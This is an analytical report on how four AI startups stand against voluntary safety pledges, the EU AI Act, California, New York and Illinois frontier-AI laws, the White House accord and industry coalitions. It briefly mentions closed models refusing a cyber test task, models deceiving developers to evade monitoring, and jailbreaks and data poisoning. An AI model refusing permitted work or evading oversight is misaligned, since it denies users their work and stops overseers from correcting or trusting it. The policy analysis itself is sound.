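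The partners would be in a good position to ask for more. The Energy Department's laboratories include those that design America's nuclear weapons, and few organisations could better judge whether a model reveals dangerous nuclear knowledge. South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments, so it could reasonably expect a supplier of its national AI to have a safety framework. Open weights would help, because a government can test Beam on its own machines without asking Reflection. The company advertises this independence on its website, offering public-sector customers "full control over governance, security, and long-term operation". Full control also leaves customers with much of the responsibility for safety, which is close to the view of Mistral's Arthur Mensch that users should manage a model's dangers.

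Reflection also joined other companies in signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter defending open weights. The letter is not a safety pledge, and Willison read it as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models.

### Kept, broken or uncheckable

An outsider can mark some of Reflection's promises from the public record, though several depend on details that the company has to supply.

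| Promise | Made | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights in October under Apache 2.0 | October 2026 | Published on 16 October | Kept |
| Evaluate risks before release | October 2025 | Red-teaming was under way on 5 October | Kept by the company's account; depth unconfirmed |
| Publish a technical report with safety results alongside the weights | October 2026 | Report public, in a version dated November | Report published; timing and results unconfirmed |
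| Open-source the in-house safety tests | October 2026 | Tools that measure changes in guardrails | Unconfirmed; the tools may be something else |
| Publish a model card | October 2026 | Not mentioned in coverage of the release | Unconfirmed |
| Invest in security research against misuse | October 2025 | No amount or project named | Uncheckable |
| Invest in responsible deployment standards | October 2025 | Standards not described | Uncheckable |
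| Release only models that meet the lab's risk thresholds | Job advertisement | No thresholds given | Uncheckable without both thresholds and scores |

Reflection has not clearly broken any of its promises. It could hardly have broken those of 2025, because it never said how much investment would be enough. Anyone can, however, check whether it kept the unconfirmed promises of 2026 by comparing the technical report and the released files with its 5 October announcement.

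## What the law requires of startups that signed nothing

Several laws now address many of the same issues as the safety pledges, and they apply whether or not a company has signed one. Most of their duties begin only when a developer has used a certain amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The American state laws add a revenue test for the heaviest duties. How much the law requires of Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI beyond their voluntary commitments therefore depends largely on their training compute and revenue, which neither company has published in full.

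### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Inkling, Beam and Mistral Large 4 were all trained with far more compute than that.

Under Article 53 of the Act, the provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office;
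- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

These duties apply when a company supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, even as a free download. The first two do not apply if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, with the same exception. Inkling and Beam carry the Apache 2.0 licence, so their developers may need only the copyright policy and the training summary.

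An open model loses its exemptions once it carries "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it as carrying systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify that.

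Article 55 fits open-weight models awkwardly. Its requirement to protect a model from theft matters only until the weights are released, and a provider can meet the duty to report incidents only for those it hears about. The duties to test and to reduce risk before release are the ones that could change what an open-weight developer does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Recalling an open-weight model would only stop new downloads from the official source. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most startups the limit is €15 million, because their turnover is below €500 million. Reflection rents computing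 power for roughly $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch, so an order to keep a model off the European market would probably worry it more than a €15 million fine, which would equal a few days' rent.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Mistral therefore has extra time for older models such as Large 24.11, but not for Large 4.

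Thinking Machines Lab has not signed the Code of Practice, so it would have to show compliance another way. It could submit its own tests of Inkling and its outside testers' reports, but it would have more trouble showing when it considers a risk unacceptable, because it has published no threshold. Non-signatories also have no place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says signatories use the taskforce to work towards applying the code coherently.

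Safe Superintelligence does not yet have the duties of a provider, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The company could train a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on those duties, as long as it released nothing in Europe.

### Which models cross the European line

None of the three companies with models has published a total for training compute, but outsiders can estimate the largest part of it. Pretraining is the phase in which a model learns to predict text. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to see how each parameter should change takes about four more. The total is therefore about

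C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Only active parameters count because Inkling, Beam and Large 4 each use a small part of the network for any one token. Thinking Machines Lab gives 41 billion active parameters for Inkling, out of 975 billion. Its model card does not include the number of training tokens, for which the estimate uses a figure of 45 trillion.

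| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining compute | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Just over | About a ninth |
| Beam | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About a third | About a thirtieth |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown | Reached at 34 trillion tokens | Reached at 340 trillion tokens |

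Inkling's estimated pretraining compute is only slightly above the EU threshold, and with 10 per cent fewer tokens it would fall just below. But the formula leaves out all compute used after pretraining and some of the compute needed to process long texts, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Inkling is therefore probably presumed to pose systemic risk, in which case its open licence gives Thinking Machines no exemption.

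Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts the computation used for any activity intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, clearly counts too. The Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate the total either from the model's architecture, as above, or from how many chips it used, for how long and how intensively.

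Beam's pretraining fell about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations short of the threshold, so whether the model crossed it depends on the rest of its training. Suppose that Reflection generated each token of reinforcement-learning practice once, at two operations per active parameter, and trained on it once, at six. It would then need about 36 trillion of these tokens to reach the threshold, roughly one and a half times as many as in pretraining. That would be a very large amount of reinforcement learning, though a developer that generates many answers and discards most of them would also spend compute on the discarded ones. It is also unclear how much of the compute for Beam's two specialist teachers a regulator would add. Only Reflection has the records needed to work out whether Beam crossed the threshold.

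For Large 4, the number of chips is a better guide, and it suggests the model is above the European threshold. Even at full speed, which no training run sustains, Mistral's chips would need about four months to reach the 10²⁶ threshold that American states use, so Large 4 is probably below it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding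 calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | | Yes |
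| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | | Yes |

The framework must cover much of what companies promised at Seoul, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and internal governance. California's legislators justified it by noting that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice but reported inconsistently. They left out the central Seoul promise, however. A developer must review its mitigations when deciding whether to release a model, but SB 53 does not require it to name a risk at which it would stop. A developer that includes such a rule in its framework must follow it. Non-compliance can cost up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

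SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it. The law also measures risk differently from how Thinking Machines Lab does. A developer may disregard the danger of information that people can already find in much the same form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". If a company above both thresholds released a model that gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, it could not dismiss the risk by showing that another downloadable model gave the same help.

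New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It uses the same compute and revenue tests and most of the same duties. The Senate's amended text is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them. A privately held company must list every owner with a stake of 5 per cent or more. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A startup above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold would therefore have duties in New York but face no fine under that clause.

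Illinois goes further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year will have to hire an outside auditor annually, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, and penalties match New York's. Some disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027. The framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. An audit would show whether a company does what its framework promises, which outsiders have been unable to establish for voluntary pledges.

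For now, few of these duties are likely to apply to the four companies. A model with Inkling's 41 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion tokens of pretraining to cross 10²⁶ operations, and Beam's pretraining used about a thirtieth of that compute. Their successors may cross the threshold. FutureSearch cites a report by The Information that Reflection plans a larger version of its model for early 2027.

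The revenue test exempts well-funded startups for longer, because investment, such as the billions Safe Superintelligence has raised, does not count as revenue. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million, and even the top of its range, $380 million, is below the $500 million threshold. Mistral is closer. FutureSearch puts its annualised revenue at about $312 million two and a half years after its founding, or around October 2025. If sales have kept growing, Mistral's 2026 revenue, which will count in 2027, could exceed the threshold.

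An acquisition could change whether a startup meets the revenue test, because the test includes affiliates, meaning companies under common control. FutureSearch cites October 2026 press reports that Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or buy it. If Nvidia bought Reflection, the startup would meet the test immediately, whatever its own revenue. A minority stake without control would not have this effect.

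Safe Superintelligence is the hardest case for these laws. A developer comes under SB 53 when it starts a training run meant to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it never releases the model. The company planned to increase its computing power roughly tenfold with Nvidia, so it may cross that threshold or may already have. It would then have to report critical incidents, including any in which a model deceived its developer to evade monitoring and thereby materially increased catastrophic risk. Theft of the weights would count as a critical incident only if it led to death or injury. Because the company has no significant revenue, it would not have to describe how it protects unreleased weights or report the risks of internal use, the duties that matter most for a lab that keeps its models to itself.

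SB 53's ban on misleading statements could still affect Safe Superintelligence, which claims that its safety will always remain ahead of its capabilities. Under the law, a frontier developer in California may not make a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and a goal this vague would be hard to prove false. Even so, SB 53 would give a state official a reason to compare the claim with what happens inside the company, which no pledge currently does.

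California's legislators knowingly left out smaller developers to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but they recorded that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The 10²⁶ threshold will become less useful if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute. Using less compute is one of Reflection's aims with Beam, because it wants to cut costs. Revenue is an even poorer measure of danger, although it does indicate which companies can afford lawyers and auditors.

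### The White House exemption for open weights

The federal government has a separate, voluntary scheme. Under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before they share it with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026). A classified benchmarking process was to determine which models qualified.

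On 4 August, officials described the resulting framework to large AI companies at the White House. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on several people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but excludes open ones. It also may not be read as restricting open models after their release. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the tests would not apply to open-weight models from Chinese developers.

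There is good evidence for the exemption, but outsiders cannot check its wording because the White House kept the framework private. The exemption may also be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. FutureSearch nevertheless described the exemption as final in its account of August, and said it removed a possible obstacle to Beam's release.

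The exemption did not free Reflection, Thinking Machines and Mistral from a legal duty, because submitting models was voluntary for every company. But they may have lost a chance to have the government test their models. Open-weight companies were unsure whether they could submit models, and some feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

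The safety reasoning is hard to defend, because a government review before release is most valuable for open weights, which nobody can recall. The practical counterargument is that a voluntary American review would not stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their weights and could slow only American ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, The Straits Times reported, and warned that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

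If Safe Superintelligence released a closed model at the frontier, it would be a natural candidate for the review. It is the only one of the four companies that the scheme, as described, was clearly designed to cover, but it could still decline to take part.

### The four companies under each law

The table shows the legal position in December 2026 and the duties already scheduled to begin later. "Undisclosed" marks answers that depend on figures the companies have not published. The Illinois entries assume that the state's compute test matches those of California and New York.

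| Law | Mistral | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for all general-purpose models | Apply; some exemptions possible for open models | None before a release in the EU | Copyright policy and training summary at least | Copyright policy and training summary at least |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Probable for Large 4; compute undisclosed | None before a release in the EU | Probable for Inkling, by a thin margin; compute undisclosed | Possible for Beam; reinforcement-learning compute undisclosed |
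| California SB 53, all frontier developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Unlikely for Large 4; compute undisclosed | Possible even without a release; compute undisclosed | Unlikely for Inkling; later models undisclosed | Very unlikely for Beam; next model undisclosed |
| California SB 53, framework duties above $500 million revenue | Not unless it passes both tests; compute and 2026 revenue undisclosed | No, without product revenue | Not unless it passes both tests; compute and revenue undisclosed | No on forecast revenue, unless a large company buys it |
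| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same tests as California | Same tests, if it develops or operates a model in New York | Same tests as California | Same tests as California |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | Depends on 2027 revenue and on compute | No, unless it earns revenue first | Depends on 2027 revenue and on compute | No on forecast revenue, unless a large company buys it |
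| White House review before release (voluntary) | Open models exempt | Could take part with a frontier model | Open models exempt | Open models exempt |

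## Industry coalitions and the agreements of 2026

Few of these laws bind the four companies yet, so agreements among developers are still the main way for them to accept duties beyond their own promises. None of the four belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, or signed the September 2026 White House accord on AI safety. But Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines joined a coalition that Nvidia set up that year to build open models.

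### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a non-profit concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before companies made their pledge at Seoul, according to the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

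The Forum develops best practices, supports safety research and shares information among companies, governments and researchers, mainly about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its members' fees fund it, and it does not lobby, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Anyone can read its briefs for free, so a startup doesn't need to join to learn how the large developers write a safety framework.

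The main thing non-members miss is confidential information. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of it, which the Forum described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as groups trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it;
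- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

The agreement took about a year to work out with the members' lawyers, partly because rivals who exchange information can violate antitrust law. By February 2026 members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a plan to then try sharing with companies outside the Forum, "starting with other frontier AI companies". There is no public sign that any of the four companies took part.

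Such warnings would help Mistral protect its own service. A developer releasing open weights would need the information before release, when it can still retrain the model or withhold it.

### Whether any of the four would qualify

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 criteria, set out in *Membership*, require an applicant to prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The applicant must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must support outside research and evaluations, help fund the Forum for at least three years, and have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release.

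The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it beats every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous abilities. A model released in October 2026 therefore has to beat those available in October 2025, not the current leaders. Mistral Large 4 probably passes this capability test. Its cyber scores are close to those of the best models from the same year, although some closed models scored badly on one of those tests because they refused the task.

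The table sets the four companies against the other main criteria, using what they have made public.

| Company | Frontier model | Published guidelines on severe risks | Review that can delay a release | Outside research and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Probably, with Large 4 | None known | None described | Outside red-teaming of Large 4 |
| Safe Superintelligence | None released | None | None described | None known |
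| Thinking Machines Lab | Plausible, with Inkling 2 Small | Partial, in the July 2026 post | Held back Inkling-Small until testing ended | Four named testers; research grants |
| Reflection AI | Uncertain for Beam | No thresholds published | Described in a job advertisement | Open weights and customisation tools |

Thinking Machines comes closest to qualifying for the Forum. It could point to a release it delayed for testing, which is better evidence than a policy, and it would mainly have to finish the fuller framework it has promised. Mistral has the stronger model, but it failed to produce a framework after Seoul, and the lack of a published one would probably keep it out of the Forum too. Safe Superintelligence could show its research to the Forum in confidence, as it did to Nvidia, but it would still have to publish guidelines.

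Openness would not disqualify anyone. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models when it joined.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2024 that all its members had signed the Seoul commitments, but fourteen of the twenty companies that eventually signed are not members. Six of those fourteen, including xAI, Nvidia and Cohere, have published safety frameworks, so they had already done much of the work that membership requires. The Forum is small and had not grown in the two years before Meserole's testimony, and it is normal for companies to stay outside it even when they have kept their Seoul promise to publish.

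### Pacing and embedded evaluators

The pledges that companies made at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 concerned sharing anonymised data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages and cultural settings. They have little bearing on severe risks and do not commit a signatory to any limit on what it builds.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies, directly addressed the speed of development. Companies could not join it, and the signatories made no promises about their own work. They asked for tools that would have to exist before companies could agree to use them. Sutskever's supporting comment is the clearest response from anyone at the four companies.

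Anthropic went further in September. When Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing the industry, he said his company was "unilaterally committing" to the first part of his three-part plan, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI promised to match it.

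The outside testers of Inkling saw one model before its release. An evaluator with permanent access could also see models that a company uses only internally, watch how staff respond to a bad result, and notice if a company trained a model differently than it claimed. How much of this happens will depend on details the companies have not yet settled, such as who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish.

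An embedded evaluator would meet the main objection to Safe Superintelligence's silence, which is that nobody outside the company can check whether safety is staying ahead of capabilities. It would also be riskier for Safe Superintelligence than for Anthropic, because a small laboratory with one closely guarded idea has more to lose from a single leak, and a permanent visitor would learn a larger share of what it knows. A confidentiality agreement would reduce the risk but not remove it.

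None of the four has publicly matched the pledge. Arthur Mensch's "Don't pace" was a response to Amodei's call for a slowdown. It doesn't show what Mistral thinks of evaluators, because a company could let them in without slowing down. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection do not appear to have responded to Amodei.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is one page long and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

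1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

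The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they named no common auditor or testing method, so each signatory can choose its own. The four layers also do not include a level of risk at which a company must stop, which was the central promise of the Seoul commitments. The accord is stronger than Seoul in one respect, because it brings in an outside auditor and a board committee, while the Seoul text lets companies decide how to hold themselves to account.

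Two of the layers would suit Safe Superintelligence, since they cover training as well as release. The others would burden any small company, which would need staff to build the controls, different staff to check them, and directors independent enough to sit on the committee.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it himself (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*). The dinner was in late September, so other companies probably had only days to consider the text. Zuckerberg had just rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should be responsible for its own products. The accord is largely consistent with that view, because each signatory runs its own controls.

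Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both had signed the Seoul commitments and the Code of Practice, and both belong to the Forum, so not signing this text does not prove that a company opposes shared pledges. The chief executive of AMD and two executives of Palantir, a data-analysis company, also attended without signing. Nobody from the four startups appears in press accounts of the meeting, though the published guest lists are incomplete.

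*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still counted six signatories on 26 October, and no others had come to light by December. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, observed that the controls did not appear to apply to the wider industry. There is no known procedure for other companies to sign. Mistral's position is odder still, because it would have been joining six American companies in a pact drawn up in the White House.

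### Testing agreements with governments

Governments also test models under agreements with individual companies. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed its first two agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to its announcement, which OrangeSlices AI reprinted as *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CIO Dive reported that CAISI evaluates these companies' models both before and after release.

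None of the four startups is among the five companies, and no formal agreement is known between any of them and Britain's equivalent institute. Unnamed state authorities were among the testers of Mistral Large 4, though, so at least one government examined that model before its weights were public.

Reflection already works with the Energy Department and the Pentagon, so it has the contacts to ask CAISI to test its next model before release. But it may not get a test. People in the industry have complained that CAISI lacks the money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models, ETV Bharat reported, and an understaffed institute has good reason to start with the largest developers. The White House's separate testing scheme is no easier to approach, because officials had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

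### Nvidia's coalition for open models

Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026, naming Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines among its eight founding members (NVIDIA (2026)). The others were Black Forest Labs, which makes image models; the Indian developer Sarvam; and Cursor, LangChain and Perplexity, which build products on top of models. By June, the French startup H Company, Nous Research, Naver and Prime Intellect had also joined (Prime Intellect (2026)).

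The coalition is a joint engineering project. Mistral and Nvidia are building its first product, a base model, and the other members contribute data, evaluations and specialist knowledge for the model's later training. According to Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, the company will train the model on its own cloud service, release it openly and use it as the foundation for its next generation of Nemotron models.

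| | Frontier Model Forum | Nemotron Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Convened by | Four large AI developers | Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers |
| Aim | Managing severe risks from frontier models | An open model at or near the frontier |
| What members give | Fees for at least three years, published risk guidelines, staff time | Data, evaluations, expertise |
| What members receive | Confidential warnings, a say in best practices | A shared base model, access to others' expertise and computing power |
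| Members among the four | None | Mistral, Reflection, Thinking Machines |

The two rows before the last explain most of the difference. Kari Briski, an Nvidia executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that building frontier models was "a major investment most organizations can't make alone". A startup that joins the coalition gets a share in a model it could not easily afford, without having to change how it releases its own. Forum members pay to accept rules, mostly in return for protection against events that may never happen. Much of that protection also goes to the public and to rival companies, so a business that counts only its own gains will tend to undervalue it.

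Each of the three has a further commercial reason to be in Nvidia's coalition. Mistral gets to build the first model with Nvidia, whose chips it uses. Thinking Machines sells customisation through Tinker, so its customers could benefit from a better open base model. Reflection has staked its business on open American models, and the coalition supports its case that they can compete.

Nvidia also benefits from the coalition, which Turing Post describes as an attempt to make open AI development happen on Nvidia's computing power and tools. Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines and Reflection, so pleasing an investor was one reason for them to join, along with sharing a model. Safe Superintelligence also has money from Nvidia, but there is no sign that it is a member, as one would expect of a laboratory that publishes neither its models nor its methods.

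A company can join both an open coalition and a safety pledge. Naver signed the Seoul commitments, published a framework and later joined Nvidia's coalition. Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord.

### Invitations and unwillingness

None of the four companies is part of the White House accord or the American testing agreements, but they probably could not have joined. The government chose whom to deal with, and nobody has reported an invitation to any of the four. Their absence is therefore better evidence of how governments see them than of their willingness to join.

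The Forum publishes an address for membership enquiries, so a company can approach it without an invitation, but it is not publicly known whether any of the four has done so. Three of them would probably not qualify on paper today because they have published no risk guidelines. That obstacle is partly of their own making, since they could publish some. The Forum also plans to share information with outsiders, but it chooses those partners itself.

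Only the evaluator pledge was open to everyone. Any company could have matched it with its own announcement on the day Amodei published his essay, without needing a host government, an entry test or a membership fee. The silence of Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence on this pledge is therefore more informative than their absence from the accord. It is still not a refusal, since most other AI developers were also silent and a young company may want to see how the arrangement works at Anthropic first.

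Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines also cannot easily claim that they are too small or too busy for joint work, because they found the staff for Nvidia's Nemotron project. Mira Murati appeared on stage with other members when Nvidia presented it. These companies seem to join when the benefit to their own business is plain, and apparently nobody has yet offered them a safety agreement with a comparable benefit.

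Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an independent standards organisation without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would turn the three companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release, ETV Bharat reported. Small laboratories could benefit from help with testing. But if the founders build the benchmarks around their own commitments, the body will have little to measure at a company that has published none.

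## Whether safety branding predicts joining and keeping pledges

Safe Superintelligence has joined no shared pledge, although it has the strongest safety brand of the four companies. Mistral signed both pledges with almost no safety brand. The table gives each company a score from 0 to 2 on five measures, based on the public record up to early December 2026.

| Measure | Rule | Mistral | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab | Reflection AI |
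|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety branding | 2 if safety is in the name or mission; 1 if the company presents it as one of its strengths; 0 otherwise | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Joining | 1 point each for the Seoul commitments and the Code of Practice | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety framework | 2 for a published framework; 1 for a public outline; 0 for neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside testing | 2 if named outsiders tested a model before release; 1 if unnamed ones did; 0 if none are known | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
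| Kept promises | 2 if outsiders can confirm every safety promise that has fallen due; 1 if they can confirm some and know of no failure; 0 if the company missed a dated promise | 0 | None to check | 1 | 1 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Mistral could arguably score 1 for branding, because Arthur Mensch has defended unrestricted models on safety grounds, but the company does not use that argument to recruit or raise money. It scores 0 for kept promises because it missed the Seoul deadline, which is harsh given that it let outsiders test Large 4. Safe Superintelligence scores 0 for outside testing partly because it has released nothing.

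Across the four companies, the correlation between branding and joining is −0.82, on a scale from −1 to 1. It depends almost entirely on Mistral, so it isn't strong evidence that safety-branded companies avoid pledges. If Mistral's branding score were 1, the correlation would shrink to −0.33. Without Mistral, the correlation could not be calculated, because none of the other three companies has joined any pledge.

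### Two opposite predictions

There is a plausible argument that safety-branded companies should join more often than others:

1. A company that cares about safety already does most of what a pledge asks, so signing costs it little.
2. Outsiders cannot see how much a company cares, and a public pledge gives them something to check.
3. A safety-branded company therefore pays less for its signature and gets more from it.

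A company known for safety could plausibly be less likely to sign a pledge, because it already has the trust that a signature would earn. A company with a poor or unknown record has more to gain from signing, and governments and customers have more reason to press it to do so.

Signing is easier for a committed company than for an indifferent one only if somebody checks whether companies keep the pledge. Suppose a signature brings any company goodwill worth 3 units, and doing what the pledge asks is a burden of 1 unit for a committed company and 5 for an indifferent one. If outsiders check, and a company that does nothing loses the goodwill, only the committed company gains by signing. If nobody checks, the indifferent company can sign, do nothing and keep the goodwill.

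The Seoul commitments are almost unenforced, since Mistral missed the deadline and still raised billions the following year. Investors and governments can learn little from a company's signature if it can ignore the pledge with so little consequence. A company that means to keep its promises may even be less likely to sign, because it has to consider everything the pledge would require.

The argument also assumes that a safety brand reflects real commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which graded nine AI developers, found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

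Safe Superintelligence raised billions without publishing a safety framework, which fits the idea that a safety brand can replace a pledge. But its investors were also paying for Ilya Sutskever's record as a researcher, so the funding doesn't show how much they valued the brand. Anthropic is a counterexample. It probably has the best-known safety brand of any company with a product, yet it signed the Seoul commitments, the Code of Practice and the White House accord, and helped found the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike a laboratory without customers, a company that sells to businesses may need to keep showing that its safety brand is deserved.

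There is good evidence that governments push companies to make pledges, because governments assembled the Seoul list and European law gave companies a reason to sign the Code. There is little evidence that customers do the same. For instance, press accounts of Reflection's government agreements mention no safety conditions.

### How little four cases can prove

If branding had no effect and exactly one of the four companies signed a pledge, each with an equal chance, the signatory would be a company other than Safe Superintelligence 75 per cent of the time. So if only Safe Superintelligence counts as safety-branded, chance alone would usually produce the result that seems to count against branding. Safe Superintelligence being the only signatory would not have proved much either, because that would happen by chance one time in four.

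The answer also depends on the definition of a safety brand. If Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection count as safety-branded because they scored 1, Mistral is the only unbranded company, and the chance that the sole signatory is unbranded falls from three in four to one in four.

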